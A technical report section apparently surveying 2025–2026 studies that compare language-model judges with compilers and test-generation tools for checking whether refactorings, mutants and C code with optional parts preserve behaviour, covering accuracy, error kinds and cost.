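Language models find it easier to judge a run that has already happened than to judge source code. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to decide whether programs violated security requirements. It was right 61% of the time when it read the source code and 88% when it read a record of what the program did under an attempted attack. However, the record shows only one run, while a verdict on the source code has to cover every possible run.

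### What equivalence benchmarks have found

Researchers test judges on pairs of programs for which they already have an answer. EquiBench, from early 2025, has 2,400 pairs in six categories, and half the pairs in each are equivalent. Three categories come from automatic tools:

- One tool deletes code from random C programs, either useless code or code that matters.
- Another reorganises the loops and memory use of programs for graphics processors.
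- The third is a superoptimiser, which searches for a faster sequence of processor instructions with the same result.

The other three categories contain Python solutions to programming-contest problems. The two solutions differ in their algorithm, in their variable names or in both.

The best of 17 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The top score on renamed variables was 91.2%, but o3-mini scored only 59.0% on graphics programs. Li and colleagues found that models tended to reject equivalent programs if their structure had changed a lot. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but later benchmarks also show a gap in accuracy between small edits and large differences in structure.

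Language models now judge small edits almost without error, at least in short programs. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) applied one to five automatic edits to 418 introductory Python programs. Some edits are harmless, such as renaming a variable, while others change the result, such as swapping `and` with `or`. On 4,500 of the resulting pairs, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B gave the right verdict 99.69% of the time. Without a worked example in the prompt, it scored 88.02% when asked only for the verdict and 99.60% when asked to reason step by step. Li and colleagues had found that asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped the models of early 2025.

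A language model can recognise that two programs behave differently without identifying the edit responsible. Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, correctly judged whether the programs were equivalent in 94.71% of the pairs. When Saghatchian and colleagues showed it only non-equivalent pairs, with a list of the nine possible edits, it picked the one that had changed the behaviour in 54.44% of cases. The strongest model on this task, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 97.07%. All five models did much worse at reconstructing the exact sequence of edits, where the best score was 39.27%, but a validator does not need to do this because its verdict concerns only the final program.

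Even recent models miss some small edits in longer programs. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) introduces CETBench, a benchmark built from contest solutions and seven kinds of rewrite, each with a harmless and a faulty form. One rewrite negates an `if` condition. Its harmless form also swaps the two branches, while its faulty form leaves them in place. The researchers started with two identical copies of a program and applied up to five rewrites. GPT-5.1 rejected 93.0% of the faulty results and accepted 90.5% of the harmless ones. Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model, rejected only 0.2% of the faulty ones.

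GPT-5.1 rejected pairs far more often when different people had written the two programs. It accepted only about 54% of 2,000 pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, before any rewriting, while the smaller GPT-5-nano accepted 71%. Some of these rejections may be right, because two correct solutions can behave differently on inputs that the problem rules out, such as an empty list, and the prompt did not include the problem description. Mondal's *QuantumSemEval* reports a similar imbalance on quantum programs, where thirteen models reliably detected differences but often failed to recognise equivalent programs.

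Sun and colleagues did include the problem description in their August 2026 study. They paired contest solutions in C++, Java and Python, making 500 pairs of each of 15 kinds, some within one language and some across two. Of nine models, o4-mini did best. Within one language, it accepted 80% to 84% of equivalent pairs and rejected 83% to 93% of the others, and it did no worse across languages. The table compares its cross-language results with those of Mistral 7B in the same study and of GPT-5.1 on CETBench.

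| Pairs | Model | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one program after small rewrites | GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| Independent solutions, no problem description | GPT-5.1 | 54% | 85% |
| Independent solutions in two languages | o4-mini | 81–85% | 87–93% |
| Independent solutions in two languages | Mistral 7B | 100% | 1–2% |

Mistral 7B answered "yes" almost every time it was asked whether two programs were equivalent. On a benchmark with equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, this consistent bias gives about 50% accuracy, the same as random guessing. As a validator, the model would accept nearly every faulty change.

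The o4-mini model was less accurate on harder problems, both for equivalent and for non-equivalent pairs. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs it accepted fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, while the share of non-equivalent pairs it wrongly accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. A "yes" was also more likely when the two programs had similar structures, even after controlling for difficulty, length, language and whether the programs really were equivalent. This is a problem for checking refactorings, because a faulty refactoring usually looks very much like the original.

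Some of a model's apparent mistakes come from the benchmark's labels. Sun and colleagues selected 81 pairs on which o4-mini disagreed with the benchmark in at least two of three runs. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected nine. The researchers examined the other 72 by hand and found o4-mini's verdict defensible in 17. In 13 of these, the problem allowed several valid outputs, so two accepted solutions could print different ones. In the other 4, the model had found a genuine counterexample. Other datasets have worse labels. *CodeWalk* (2026) used two methods of generating tests to re-examine 852 pairs that an earlier collection listed as non-equivalent, and both methods confirmed the difference in only 159.

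Newer models did better on the 72 pairs, though not consistently. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash both agreed with the benchmark on 19 pairs, Opus alone on another 17, and Gemini alone on another 12. All three models disagreed with it on the remaining 24, some of which may be among the mislabelled pairs. None of these studies includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so their scores probably understate what a judge can do now.

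### How judges go wrong

That leaves 55 real mistakes by o4-mini. Most belong to four kinds, which also turn up in other models.

**Stopping at similarity.** In 11 cases the model recognised the same general algorithm in both programs and accepted them without comparing the details. In one of these, both programs built their answer greedily, taking the best available item at each step, but they chose the items differently. A simpler pair has the same trap. This function schedules meetings in one room and counts how many fit:

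```python
def count(meetings):
    meetings.sort(key=lambda m: m.end)   # other version: m.start
    free, n = 0, 0
    for m in meetings:
        if m.start >= free:
            n, free = n + 1, m.end
    return n
```

Both versions sort the meetings and take each one that does not overlap the last one taken. For meetings at 0–10, 1–2 and 3–4, sorting by end time selects the two short meetings, but sorting by start time selects only the long one.

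**Missing a side effect.** The largest group, with 21 cases, consists of errors about concrete details of execution, such as an assignment that changes what later lines do. One case involved two ways of finding prime factors, simplified here:

```python
def factors_1(x, primes):
    found = set()
    for p in primes:
        if x % p == 0:
            found.add(p)
    return found

def factors_2(x, primes):
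    found = set()
    for p in primes:
        while x % p == 0:
            found.add(p)
            x //= p          # x gets smaller
    if x > 1:
        found.add(x)         # add what is left
    return found
```

The model's explanation was that both programs collect prime divisors. But the second program divides `x` by each factor it finds, which can leave another factor at the end. With `x` = 14 and the primes 2, 3 and 5, the first program returns only 2, while the second returns 2 and 7.

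**Misreading a language rule.** Another 11 cases turned on the behaviour of a language feature or library function. One program relied on Java's `binarySearch`, which may return the position of any matching element if there are duplicates, and the model assumed a particular one. Gheyi and colleagues describe a refactoring that GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted in all five runs. NetBeans had replaced a variable with its value:

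```java
// Before
Integer n = flag ? 1 : 2;
n.byteValue();

// After
(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue();   // does not compile
```

The old version stores the number in `n`, so Java converts it to an `Integer` object, which has methods. The new version has no `n`, so the expression remains a plain `int`, which has no methods. GPT-5.4 wrongly described the expression as an `Integer` in its explanation. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct rule every time, so a generally stronger model can still be wrong about a particular rule.

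**Losing an invariant.** An invariant is a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats, and it is often what makes two different loops equivalent. Six cases involved a misunderstanding of this sort of property. In one, the model treated the fact that two programs moved their position markers in opposite directions as evidence that they differed. These functions also move in opposite directions, but they always return the same count:

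```python
# a is sorted from smallest to largest
def pairs_1(a, limit):
    n, j = 0, len(a) - 1
    for i in range(len(a)):
        while j >= 0 and a[i] + a[j] > limit:
            j -= 1
        n += j + 1
    return n

def pairs_2(a, limit):
    n, j = 0, 0
    for i in reversed(range(len(a))):
        while j < len(a) and a[i] + a[j] <= limit:
            j += 1
        n += j
    return n
```

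Both functions add to `n` the number of elements that can join `a[i]` without exceeding the limit. The first function starts with the smallest `a[i]`, so that number falls as the loop continues, and the second starts with the largest, so it rises. A judge that misses this sees only that one marker moves left and the other right, and wrongly reports that the functions differ.

The remaining six mistakes came mostly from gaps in mathematical or problem-specific knowledge. A verdict's explanation does not always reveal such errors, since a correct verdict can rest on bad reasoning. On CETBench, Oza and colleagues found many cases where a model correctly rejected a pair but blamed a harmless difference in the algorithm and overlooked the faulty rewrite.

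### When the judge sees only part of the program

The programs in these benchmarks fit into a prompt, but many real projects do not. A common substitute is the diff, which lists the removed and added lines with a few unchanged lines around them. Gheyi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4 on 44 refactorings that they made with IntelliJ IDEA in five open-source Java projects of 38,000 to 674,000 lines. They asked GPT-5.4 to adapt their original prompt to diffs, and it added a verdict, "unknown", for cases where the diff did not show enough to judge the change.

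GPT-5.4 gave that verdict for 18 of the 44 changes. In several, the refactoring had renamed, moved or removed a public or protected member, but the diff did not show every place that used the old one. Other diffs left out subclasses, imports or constructors. In some cases the visible lines were consistent, but the verdict depended on whether another file implemented a moved method or whether a field was still accessible from another package. The faulty Push Down Method change in Eclipse could cause the same problem in a large class. The diff would show `m` moving from B to C but might not show `B.k`, the method that `m` now calls by mistake.

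The other 26 verdicts are hard to assess because the researchers had no independent check of the whole projects. GPT-5.4 accepted 24 changes, and the researchers agreed that the visible lines supported those verdicts, but any of the changes could still break code outside the diff. It rejected the other two for changing behaviour, but the researchers could not confirm that they did. A human reviewer who saw only the diff would face the same difficulty.

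An obvious remedy is to let the model search the rest of the project. Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested this on bug fixes in Python projects in *Agentic Code Reasoning*. The judge was an agent, a model that can issue commands and read the results over many steps. It could open and search files but not run the project or its tests. It had to predict whether two patches for the same bug would pass and fail the same tests, which is a narrower question than whether they behave the same on every input.

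In one case from the web framework Django, simplified here, the patches had to produce the last two digits of a year:

```python
# First patch
digits = format(year, "04d")[-2:]

# Second patch
digits = "%02d" % (year % 100)
```

For the year 476, both patches seem to give "76", and a judge that assumed `format` was Python's usual function called them equivalent. But the file being patched defines its own `format` function, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch crashes. The agent found this definition by searching the file, and a diff would probably not have shown it.

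On 200 patches, half of them correct, the judges compared each patch with the known correct fix:

| What the judge could use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem description and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus the full contents of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Search of the whole project | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Search, plus a form to fill in | 91.5% | 93.0% | 

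Search alone made little difference, and it helped Opus no more than the full contents of the changed files did. Accuracy rose clearly only when the prompt also contained a form that required the agent to state what each patch changes, trace each test through the code and then draw a conclusion. With the form, Opus took about 38 steps per patch instead of 20. Ugare and Chandra did not try the form without search on this task, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on having both.

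Some of the remaining errors occurred because the agent assumed what a function did without tracing it. In others, the agent noticed a real difference but dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. Search could not help when a patch called a function from an outside library whose source was unavailable, so the agent guessed the function's behaviour from its name. Search also cannot examine the outside programs that use a library.

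## Which is more accurate when both check the same changes?

Three studies from 2026 ran executable checks and language models on the same code. One tested them on faulty Java refactorings, one on small edits made for mutation testing, and one on compilation errors in C programs with optional parts. On the refactorings, the best model did about as well as the best tool. On the other two tasks, the best models scored well above the tools, partly because many programs did not build and partly because one tool checked only some of what a compiler checks.

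### 226 faulty refactorings

The most direct comparison uses the 226 refactoring bugs that Gheyi and colleagues rebuilt from user reports. Of these, 185 cause compilation errors and 41 change behaviour. Users filed the reports between 2005 and 2024, 89 about NetBeans, 73 about Eclipse and 64 about IntelliJ IDEA. The bugs involve 47 kinds of refactoring, most often Move Method. The original programs have 3 to 28 lines, about 11 on average.

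A model scored a point for rejecting a change only if it also gave the right reason. If the new program did not compile, the model had to give "compilation error" as the reason. If the behaviour changed, the model had to say so and write a test that compiled with both versions and passed on only one.

| Validator | Compilation errors (of 185) | Behaviour changes (of 41) | Total (of 226) |
|---|---|---|---|
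| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185 | 40 | 225 |
| SafeRefactor | 180 | 41 | 221 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 178 | 40 | 218 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 176 | 38 | 214 |
| GPT-5.4 | 174 | 38 | 212 |
| javac 21 (the Java compiler) | 185 | not checked | 185 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 144 | 38 | 182 |

SafeRefactor, which generates its own tests, gave no verdict on five of the 226 bugs because it needs an old version of Java and could not build the original programs. The scoring counts these as wrong answers. All five are compilation errors that javac 21 catches, so a developer who ran javac 21 first and then SafeRefactor on whatever compiled would have found all 226 bugs.

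Gemini's lead over SafeRefactor alone is too small to mean much. On six bugs, exactly one of the two was right, Gemini on five and SafeRefactor on one. If each of these bugs were equally likely to favour either validator, a split at least that uneven would occur with probability

2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.22.

The models differ much more among themselves. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 27.9%, and Llama 3.2, with 3 billion, scored zero, partly because both sometimes failed to follow the required answer format. GPT-OSS-20B did worse than a program that always answers "compilation error", which would score 185.

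### Wrong reasons and wrong verdicts

A developer who only wants to know whether to keep a change cares less about why it was rejected. GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B each gave 1,130 answers over five runs. GPT-5.4 made 66 errors, and it accepted the faulty change in 26 of them. In the other 40, it rejected the change but gave the wrong reason or wrote a test that failed to compile or to show the difference. Its recall was therefore 97.7% when judged only on whether it rejected the faulty changes, compared with an average score of 94.2% when every error counts. For GPT-OSS-20B, 124 of 244 errors were false acceptances, so its recall was 89.0%, compared with an average score of 78.4%.

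The same distinction separates models with the same score in the table. Claude and GPT-OSS-20B both scored 38 out of 41 on behaviour changes. Claude accepted the three changes it missed, while GPT-OSS-20B rejected all 41, but three of its tests did not expose the difference in behaviour. The only point Gemini lost was for a test that did not compile, so it accepted none of the 226 faulty changes.

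Models also make different mistakes from a compiler. In 30 answers, GPT-5.4 described a change of behaviour in a program that could not run. Running javac first would remove this kind of error.

### Stability between runs

GPT-5.4 scored between 93.8% and 94.7% across the five runs. For 92.5% of the bugs, it was either right every time or wrong every time. GPT-OSS-20B was this consistent on only 64.2% of the bugs, and its score ranged from 75.7% to 80.5%. The 182 in the table is from its best run. The researchers also chose its temperature after trying eleven values on the same bugs, so 80.5% slightly overstates its accuracy.

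Repeating the question helped GPT-OSS-20B find more bugs. It identified every behaviour change at least once in three attempts, but missed 16 compilation errors in all five. GPT-5.4 missed one behaviour change and five compilation errors in all five attempts. Counting a bug as found if any of the five runs was right raises GPT-5.4's score to 97.3% and GPT-OSS-20B's to 92.9%, but a user who doesn't know the answer cannot tell which run is right.

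The most worrying result is that GPT-5.4's score on the behaviour changes fell from 92.7% to 58.5% at temperature zero. Fifteen of the 17 misses were false acceptances. Its score on compilation errors stayed at about 95%.

Temperature alone does not easily explain this drop. The prompt asked for the verdict first, and GPT-5.4 ran without a separate reasoning stage, so for each of the 15 changes it accepted at temperature zero, "yes" should have been at least as probable as "no". Over five runs at the default temperature, the model should then have accepted these changes at least about 37 times out of 75. It accepted a behaviour change only 10 times in those runs, counting all 41 cases. Something else may have differed between the runs, such as the version of the model behind OpenAI's service. The cause is unclear because there was only one run at zero, but the drop means that users cannot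 assume the higher score will carry over to another configuration.

### Correct refactorings

Every change in the main benchmark is faulty, so its scores don't measure false alarms. Gheyi and colleagues therefore tested two models on 50 correct refactorings of small generated programs. GPT-5.4 accepted 48 and rejected the other two with tests based on reflection, while GPT-OSS-20B accepted 43. With so few cases, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be about 1% to 13% for GPT-5.4 and 7% to 26% for GPT-OSS-20B.

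Even a low false-alarm rate matters if most changes are correct. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 refactorings are faulty, and a judge catches all 10 but rejects 4% of the correct ones. It then raises about 40 false alarms, so four out of five rejections are wrong.

This smaller test limits the comparison in two ways. The researchers let GPT-5.4 reason before answering here but not in the main benchmark, so its recall and its false alarms come from different set-ups. They also included only refactorings that SafeRefactor had already passed. SafeRefactor therefore could not have raised a false alarm on this set, and the test does not measure how often it does so elsewhere.

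### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark includes a behaviour change only if the researchers had a test that exposed it. SafeRefactor still had to find each change with its own generated tests, so finding all 41 is a real achievement. But the benchmark cannot show a model catching a fault that no test had exposed, which would be the best reason to use a model. Showing that would require faults confirmed in another way, such as LLVM bugs where a solver found a counterexample although the test suite passed.

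The programs are also easy to test. The researchers' own tests average 15 lines, and most check a single return value or printed line. Large projects are harder for both test generators and models.

The models may have seen some of the bugs before, because the reports are public and some have been online since 2005. To check how fragile the scores were, the researchers added harmless comments, unused imports and unused variables to the original programs. GPT-5.4's score went from 93.8% to 94.2% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 80.5% to 80.1%. This shows that the models can ignore such additions, but, as the researchers also say, a model that had memorised a bug report would probably still recognise the program. They warn against reading Gemini's near-perfect score as evidence that it had not seen the reports.

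An earlier study suggests how quickly models have improved. In February and March 2025, Gheyi and colleagues gave smaller models 70 faulty refactorings in Java and Python, all of which existing tools could detect. Phi-4 caught 71.4%, OpenAI's o1-mini 70% and Mistral 7B 2.9%. One tool had renamed a Python variable to `continue`, a reserved word, and both Phi-4 and Mistral 7B accepted it. The study's best figure, 84.3% for o3-mini-high, combines two models' results, because the researchers gave o3-mini-high only the bugs that o1-mini had missed.

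The best score rose from 84.3% to 99.6% in just over a year, but the two studies used different bugs and scoring. Phi-4, which was tested in both, fell from 71.4% to 27.9%. In 2025 it had to answer "yes" or "no" and explain its answer in prose, while in 2026 it had to give a precisely formatted answer and, for behaviour changes, a working test. The 2025 study also asked models to carry out 30 valid refactorings that editors had wrongly refused, and the best result was 40%. That task tests whether a model can write the new code, so it does not measure false alarms either.

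### Equivalent mutants

Mutation testing provides a benchmark with both correct and faulty changes. It measures a test suite by making small edits, called mutants, to a program and counting how many the tests detect. Some mutants do not change the program's behaviour, so no test can detect them. A validator should accept these equivalent mutants as correct transformations and reject the rest as faulty.

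Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, compared several ways of telling them apart. They took 3,302 pairs of original and mutated methods in Java and 1,088 in C, used half for training and tested on the rest. Two very different kinds of language model took part:

- **Fine-tuned models.** The researchers trained these further on the labelled pairs. One of them, UniXCoder, is tiny by current standards, with 110 million parameters. It converts a pair of methods into numbers, from which a small classifier decides whether they are equivalent.
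- **Prompted models.** These received an instruction and the two methods, and had to answer only "yes" or "no". The strongest was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

The executable check was binary comparison, which compiles both versions of the code and accepts the change if the resulting files match. The researchers used the compilers gcc and clang for C, and javac and the optimiser Soot for Java.

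Shu and colleagues report averages over equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, and the table gives the numbers of pairs these averages imply. In the last row, the non-equivalent pairs counted as accepted appear to be build failures, which the researchers scored as wrong answers.

| Method | Java: equivalent pairs accepted (of 249) | Java: non-equivalent pairs accepted (of 1,401) | C: equivalent pairs accepted (of 453) | C: non-equivalent pairs accepted (of 91) |
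|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXCoder, fine-tuned | 160 | 9 | 424 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 136 | 10 | 432 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 81 | 184 | 84 | 11 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 23 | 24 | 23 | 2 |
| Binary comparison (Soot for Java, gcc or clang for C) | 68 | 332 | 0 | 30 |

Fine-tuning made far more difference than the choice of model. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 84 of the 453 equivalent C pairs when prompted and 432 after fine-tuning. Prompted GPT-4 rejected almost every pair. Current models are much stronger and can reason before they answer, so GPT-4's poor result does not apply to them. In the SCRBench study, Qwen3-235B judged small edits to short Python programs almost perfectly.

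The fine-tuned models had an advantage they would not have in ordinary use. All the pairs come from 19 Java programs and 18 C programs, and the researchers split the pairs into training and test sets at random instead of keeping each program in one set. A model could therefore be tested on mutants of a method after training on other mutants of the same method. The study does not show how well the models would do on programs they had never seen.

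These models still accepted some obvious faults. In a program that helps aircraft avoid collisions, a mutant replaced `Cur_Vertical_Sep >= MINSEP` with `Cur_Vertical_Sep == MINSEP`. The condition now holds only when the vertical separation equals the minimum exactly, yet the best model for C judged the two versions equivalent. It also accepted this change:

```c
distance = (int)fdist;      // before
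distance = (int)--fdist;    // after: subtracts 1 first
```

Shu and colleagues count this as a false acceptance because the returned distance changes. However, the function they print writes its results through a pointer it never sets. This is undefined behaviour in C, so under refinement any replacement for the function would be acceptable.

### How to score a program that does not build

In the bottom row of the table, binary comparison appears to have accepted 332 faulty changes in Java, though it should hardly ever accept one. This is because the researchers scored every pair that failed to build as a wrong answer, counting non-equivalent pairs as accepted and equivalent pairs as rejected.

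In C, this rule produced a precision of 5.93%. Precision is the share of a method's answers of one kind that are right, and the researchers averaged it over the two possible answers. Binary comparison scored 30 acceptances, all wrong, and 514 rejections, of which 61 were right:

½ × (0/30 + 61/514) = 5.93%.

They then tried tossing a coin for each pair that did not build, and the result improved dramatically:

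| Treatment of C pairs that do not build | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Always count as wrong | 5.93% | 33.52% |
| Toss a coin | 57.01% | 62.07% |

Recall here is also averaged over both kinds of pair. The size of the improvement implies that roughly 430 of the 544 C pairs failed to build, so the original figure mostly measures how many programs the researchers could compile.

Under the more usual protocol, a pair that does not build counts as not equivalent, and precision covers only the pairs the method accepts as equivalent. Shu and colleagues report that binary comparison then reaches 100% precision, but they do not give its recall or name the language. It seems to have accepted no pairs in C, which would leave precision undefined. In Java, the figures imply that Soot accepted 68 of the 249 equivalent pairs, a recall of 27%, and none of the non-equivalent ones.

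Counting a failed build as an error makes sense for a team that needs an answer for every change, but it is misleading as a measure of whether binary comparison can be trusted when it accepts a change. It is clearest to report missing verdicts separately, as with SafeRefactor, which was right on all 221 refactorings it could analyse and gave no verdict on five others. On the Java mutants, the choice is then between binary comparison, with 68 correct acceptances and no false ones, and UniXCoder, with 160 correct acceptances and nine false ones.

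### C programs with optional parts

A successful build can also establish less than it seems to. Many C programs contain optional sections that the compiler includes only if a developer switches on a certain setting. A refactoring may compile with one combination of settings and fail with another. This simplified example comes from BusyBox, a collection of small Unix tools:

```c
#if defined(M1) && defined(M2)
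struct info { const char *name; const char *pw; };
#endif

#if defined(M2)
struct info userinfo;
#endif
```

The code fails to compile only when `M2` is on and `M1` is off, because the program then declares a variable whose type does not exist. An ordinary compiler checks one combination of settings at a time, and *n* independent settings give 2ⁿ combinations. Variability-aware tools such as TypeChef avoid checking each combination separately by analysing all the alternatives together and recording the settings under which each piece of code is present.

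Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors*, compared TypeChef with GPT-OSS-20B on 5,000 short snippets generated by ChatGPT, each with one to five settings. They compiled every combination of settings to determine which snippets were faulty, so compiling every combination is perfectly accurate here by definition. It takes at most 32 builds per snippet.

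| Validator | Faulty snippets rejected (of 2,665) | Correct snippets rejected (of 2,335) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2,597 | 226 |
| TypeChef, parsing only | 638 | 0 |
| Reject any snippet without `#define` | 2,665 | 0 |

TypeChef had low recall because the researchers used it only to break the code into tokens and parse it, while a compiler also checks names and types. About 40% of the faulty snippets failed because of problems with names, such as a variable that the program never declares, and such code can still parse without errors. The comparison therefore shows that parsing alone misses most of these faults, but it did not test a full variability-aware analysis.

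The last row shows a flaw in the benchmark. Every correct snippet contains the directive `#define` and no faulty one does, so a rule that checks only for the directive gets a perfect score. To test whether GPT-OSS-20B was using this shortcut, the researchers added or removed the directive in 200 snippets without changing which combinations failed. In the first of two runs, the model's verdict changed on eight snippets. It also changed on eight after similar edits that didn't add or remove the directive. The model probably wasn't relying on the shortcut, but such an artificial benchmark is still weak evidence about real code.

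Most of the model's false alarms came from treating one compiler warning as an error. The compiler prints this warning when a macro is defined twice with different values, but the program still compiles. GPT-OSS-20B rejected 217 of the 309 correct snippets whose only problem was this warning. Gemini 3.6 Flash, tested on a sample of 357 snippets, caught all 190 faulty ones but also rejected all 20 that produced only the warning.

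A developer may also need to know which combinations fail. GPT-OSS-20B was prompted for a minimal list of these that it could justify. When it listed complete combinations, it named only 29.5% of the failing ones. General conditions, such as "`M2` on and `M1` off" regardless of the other settings, covered 99.4% of the failing combinations, but about a fifth of the combinations they included compiled.

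Gheyi and colleagues also tested larger files, of up to 7,238 lines, from BusyBox, OpenSSL, Vim and two other projects. They planted faults in 95 files and used five others with historical bugs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, found the intended fault in 94 of the 100 files, including four of the five with historical bugs. It also reported 47 other problems, which the researchers did not verify. The set included no fault-free files, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The researchers did not run TypeChef on this set. The prompt also allowed Codex to support its findings with a compiler's output, so some of its successes may rest on executable evidence.

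### What holds across the three tasks

No ranking of tools and models by accuracy holds across all three tasks, but the pattern of errors is consistent. The tools mostly failed by reporting nothing or by leaving something unchecked. SafeRefactor could not build five programs, most of the C mutants did not compile, and TypeChef's parser did not check for undeclared names. When a tool did report a fault or a match, it was almost always right, though the refactoring study did not measure SafeRefactor's false alarms.

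The models gave an answer in nearly every case, but they made both kinds of error. GPT-OSS-20B accepted 68 faulty C snippets and rejected 226 correct ones. UniXCoder accepted far more of the equivalent Java mutants than binary comparison did, but it also accepted nine mutants that changed behaviour. The models' wrong answers look just like their correct ones, whereas a failed build is obvious to the user.

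On the refactorings, model scores ranged from 0 to 225 out of 226, a much larger gap than the one between the best model and the best tool. A result for one combination of model, prompt and temperature therefore does not reliably predict the result for another. By contrast, javac 21 produces the same result each time it compiles the same code with the same settings.

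## What do the two cost in time, money and set-up?

The price of a single check is often the smallest part of the bill. Someone first has to make the check possible, for example by getting the project to build, and someone has to look into the rejections afterwards. For *N* transformations, the total is roughly

*S* + *N* × (*c* + *r* × *h*),

where *S* is the cost of set-up, *c* the cost of one check, *r* the share of transformations that a person has to look at afterwards, and *h* the cost of each look. Researchers have measured *c* far more often than the rest.

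### The time for one check

Shu and colleagues timed the validators in their mutant study, and Gheyi and colleagues timed the models in their refactoring study.

| Validator | What it checked | Mean time per check | 100,000 checks, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXCoder, fine-tuned | Java mutants | 0.04 s | 1.2 hours |
| Binary comparison with javac | Java mutants | 1.0 s | 28 hours |
| Binary comparison with Soot | Java mutants | 2.4 s | 65 hours |
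| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | Faulty refactorings | 3.3 s | 3.8 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Faulty refactorings | 11.4 s | 13 days |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Faulty refactorings | 22.3 s | 26 days |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | Correct refactorings | 25.2 s | 29 days |
| Gemma 4 31B | Faulty refactorings | 110.7 s | 128 days |

These times come from very different machines. UniXCoder ran on a server with two data-centre graphics processors, while GPT-OSS-20B ran on a Mac mini desktop with 64 GB of memory. GPT-5.4 and Gemini ran on their providers' servers, so their times include network delay. For C, binary comparison took 1.5 seconds with gcc and 0.7 seconds with clang.

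The last column matters less if checks can run in parallel. *AutoVecCoder* (2026) describes testing AI-written C++ code on 64 dedicated processor cores, with a limit of 20 seconds for each correctness test. Even if every test ran to the limit, 100,000 of them would take under nine hours, not counting compilation. A model provider can also answer many requests at once, but a model running on a single desktop computer can answer only a few.

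For a developer waiting for an answer, the slowest responses matter as much as the average. GPT-5.4 never took longer than 44 seconds, whereas GPT-OSS-20B once took eight and a half minutes. Qwen 3.6 35B, another open-weight model, had a median of 83 seconds but a mean of 611, and one answer took six and a half hours. Llama 3.2 was the fastest model, at 1.8 seconds, but it got every case wrong.

SafeRefactor's speed depends mainly on how long it spends generating tests, which is two seconds by default. If compiling each version takes about a second, as in the mutant study, and running the tests takes a little time, a small program takes perhaps five seconds in total, close to GPT-5.4's time. Two seconds of test generation is very short for a larger program. *@tComment* (2012) used a modified version of Randoop, SafeRefactor's test generator, to look for Java methods that contradict their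 comments. On seven projects, longer runs kept finding more problems up to about one hour.

A project's own test suite can be slower still. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the running time of a comprehensive suite at several minutes to hours.

### What has to be in place first

To run a project's tests, a developer needs the right version of the language, every library the project uses, and sometimes a database or another service. Lin and colleagues call this a recurring "engineering tax" because in practice a team has to maintain a packaged, tested copy of the whole environment for every project and release. Even a prepared environment may not work every time. On a set of 100 bugs in Python projects, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code tried to run tests about 9.5 times per bug, and about two of those attempts failed because something was missing.

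Lin and colleagues also told the agent not to run tests and left the projects' libraries uninstalled. Claude Code then fixed 63 of the 100 bugs, compared with 64 when it could run anything, and took 531 seconds per bug instead of 1,028. OpenAI's Codex fixed 74 instead of 73 but saved less than a minute per bug. These savings were in writing the patches. To find out which patches worked, the researchers still had to run the official tests on all 100 bugs, which required a working environment.

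Solvers and proof assistants need a mathematical description of the language, which only a few specialists can write. Alive2's 23,000 lines still left out features that most of the SQLite changes involved. Everyone who uses the language benefits from this work, so the set-up work per check can become very small for LLVM, which compiles much of the world's software. A team with an in-house language would have to do all of that work itself.

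A model judge can need much less set-up. To use GPT-5.4, Gheyi and colleagues needed an account and a prompt. A team that cannot send its source code to an outside company needs its own hardware, and a judge that has to understand a large project needs some way to explore it. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that explores the project in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. For each bug, an agent explored an isolated copy of the project for up to 30 steps and wrote a checklist. Another model then graded 16 candidate patches against the checklist without running them. The top-graded patch worked for 40.6% of bugs, compared with 37.1% for a judge that saw only the bug description and the patches, and 22.6% for picking at random. Most of the improvement over random picking therefore came without the exploration.

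Fast, specialised models need training first. UniXCoder takes 0.04 seconds a pair, after about 43 minutes of training on 1,652 labelled pairs of Java methods. Compared with Soot, it saves enough time to make up for the training after about 1,100 pairs. Someone also has to label the training examples. Shu and colleagues used an existing collection, but labelling 1,652 pairs from scratch would take a person about 138 hours at five minutes a pair.

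Executing code can supply the labels instead, but this again requires a test environment. *RM -RF* (2026) presents a model that predicts, without running anything, whether new tests will compile and pass and whether they will improve a test suite. Its training labels came from compiling and running tests in Java, Python and Go. The model costs less to run than the tests, but it makes many wrong predictions. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69 out of 1.

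A team that wants to know how far to trust its judge also has to test it on a benchmark. Gheyi and colleagues had to build theirs, partly by hand, before they could score any model. A team using another language or another kind of transformation would need its own examples. It would also have to rerun them whenever the model or its settings changed, since GPT-5.4's score on behaviour changes fell sharply at temperature zero.

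### The bill for 100,000 transformations

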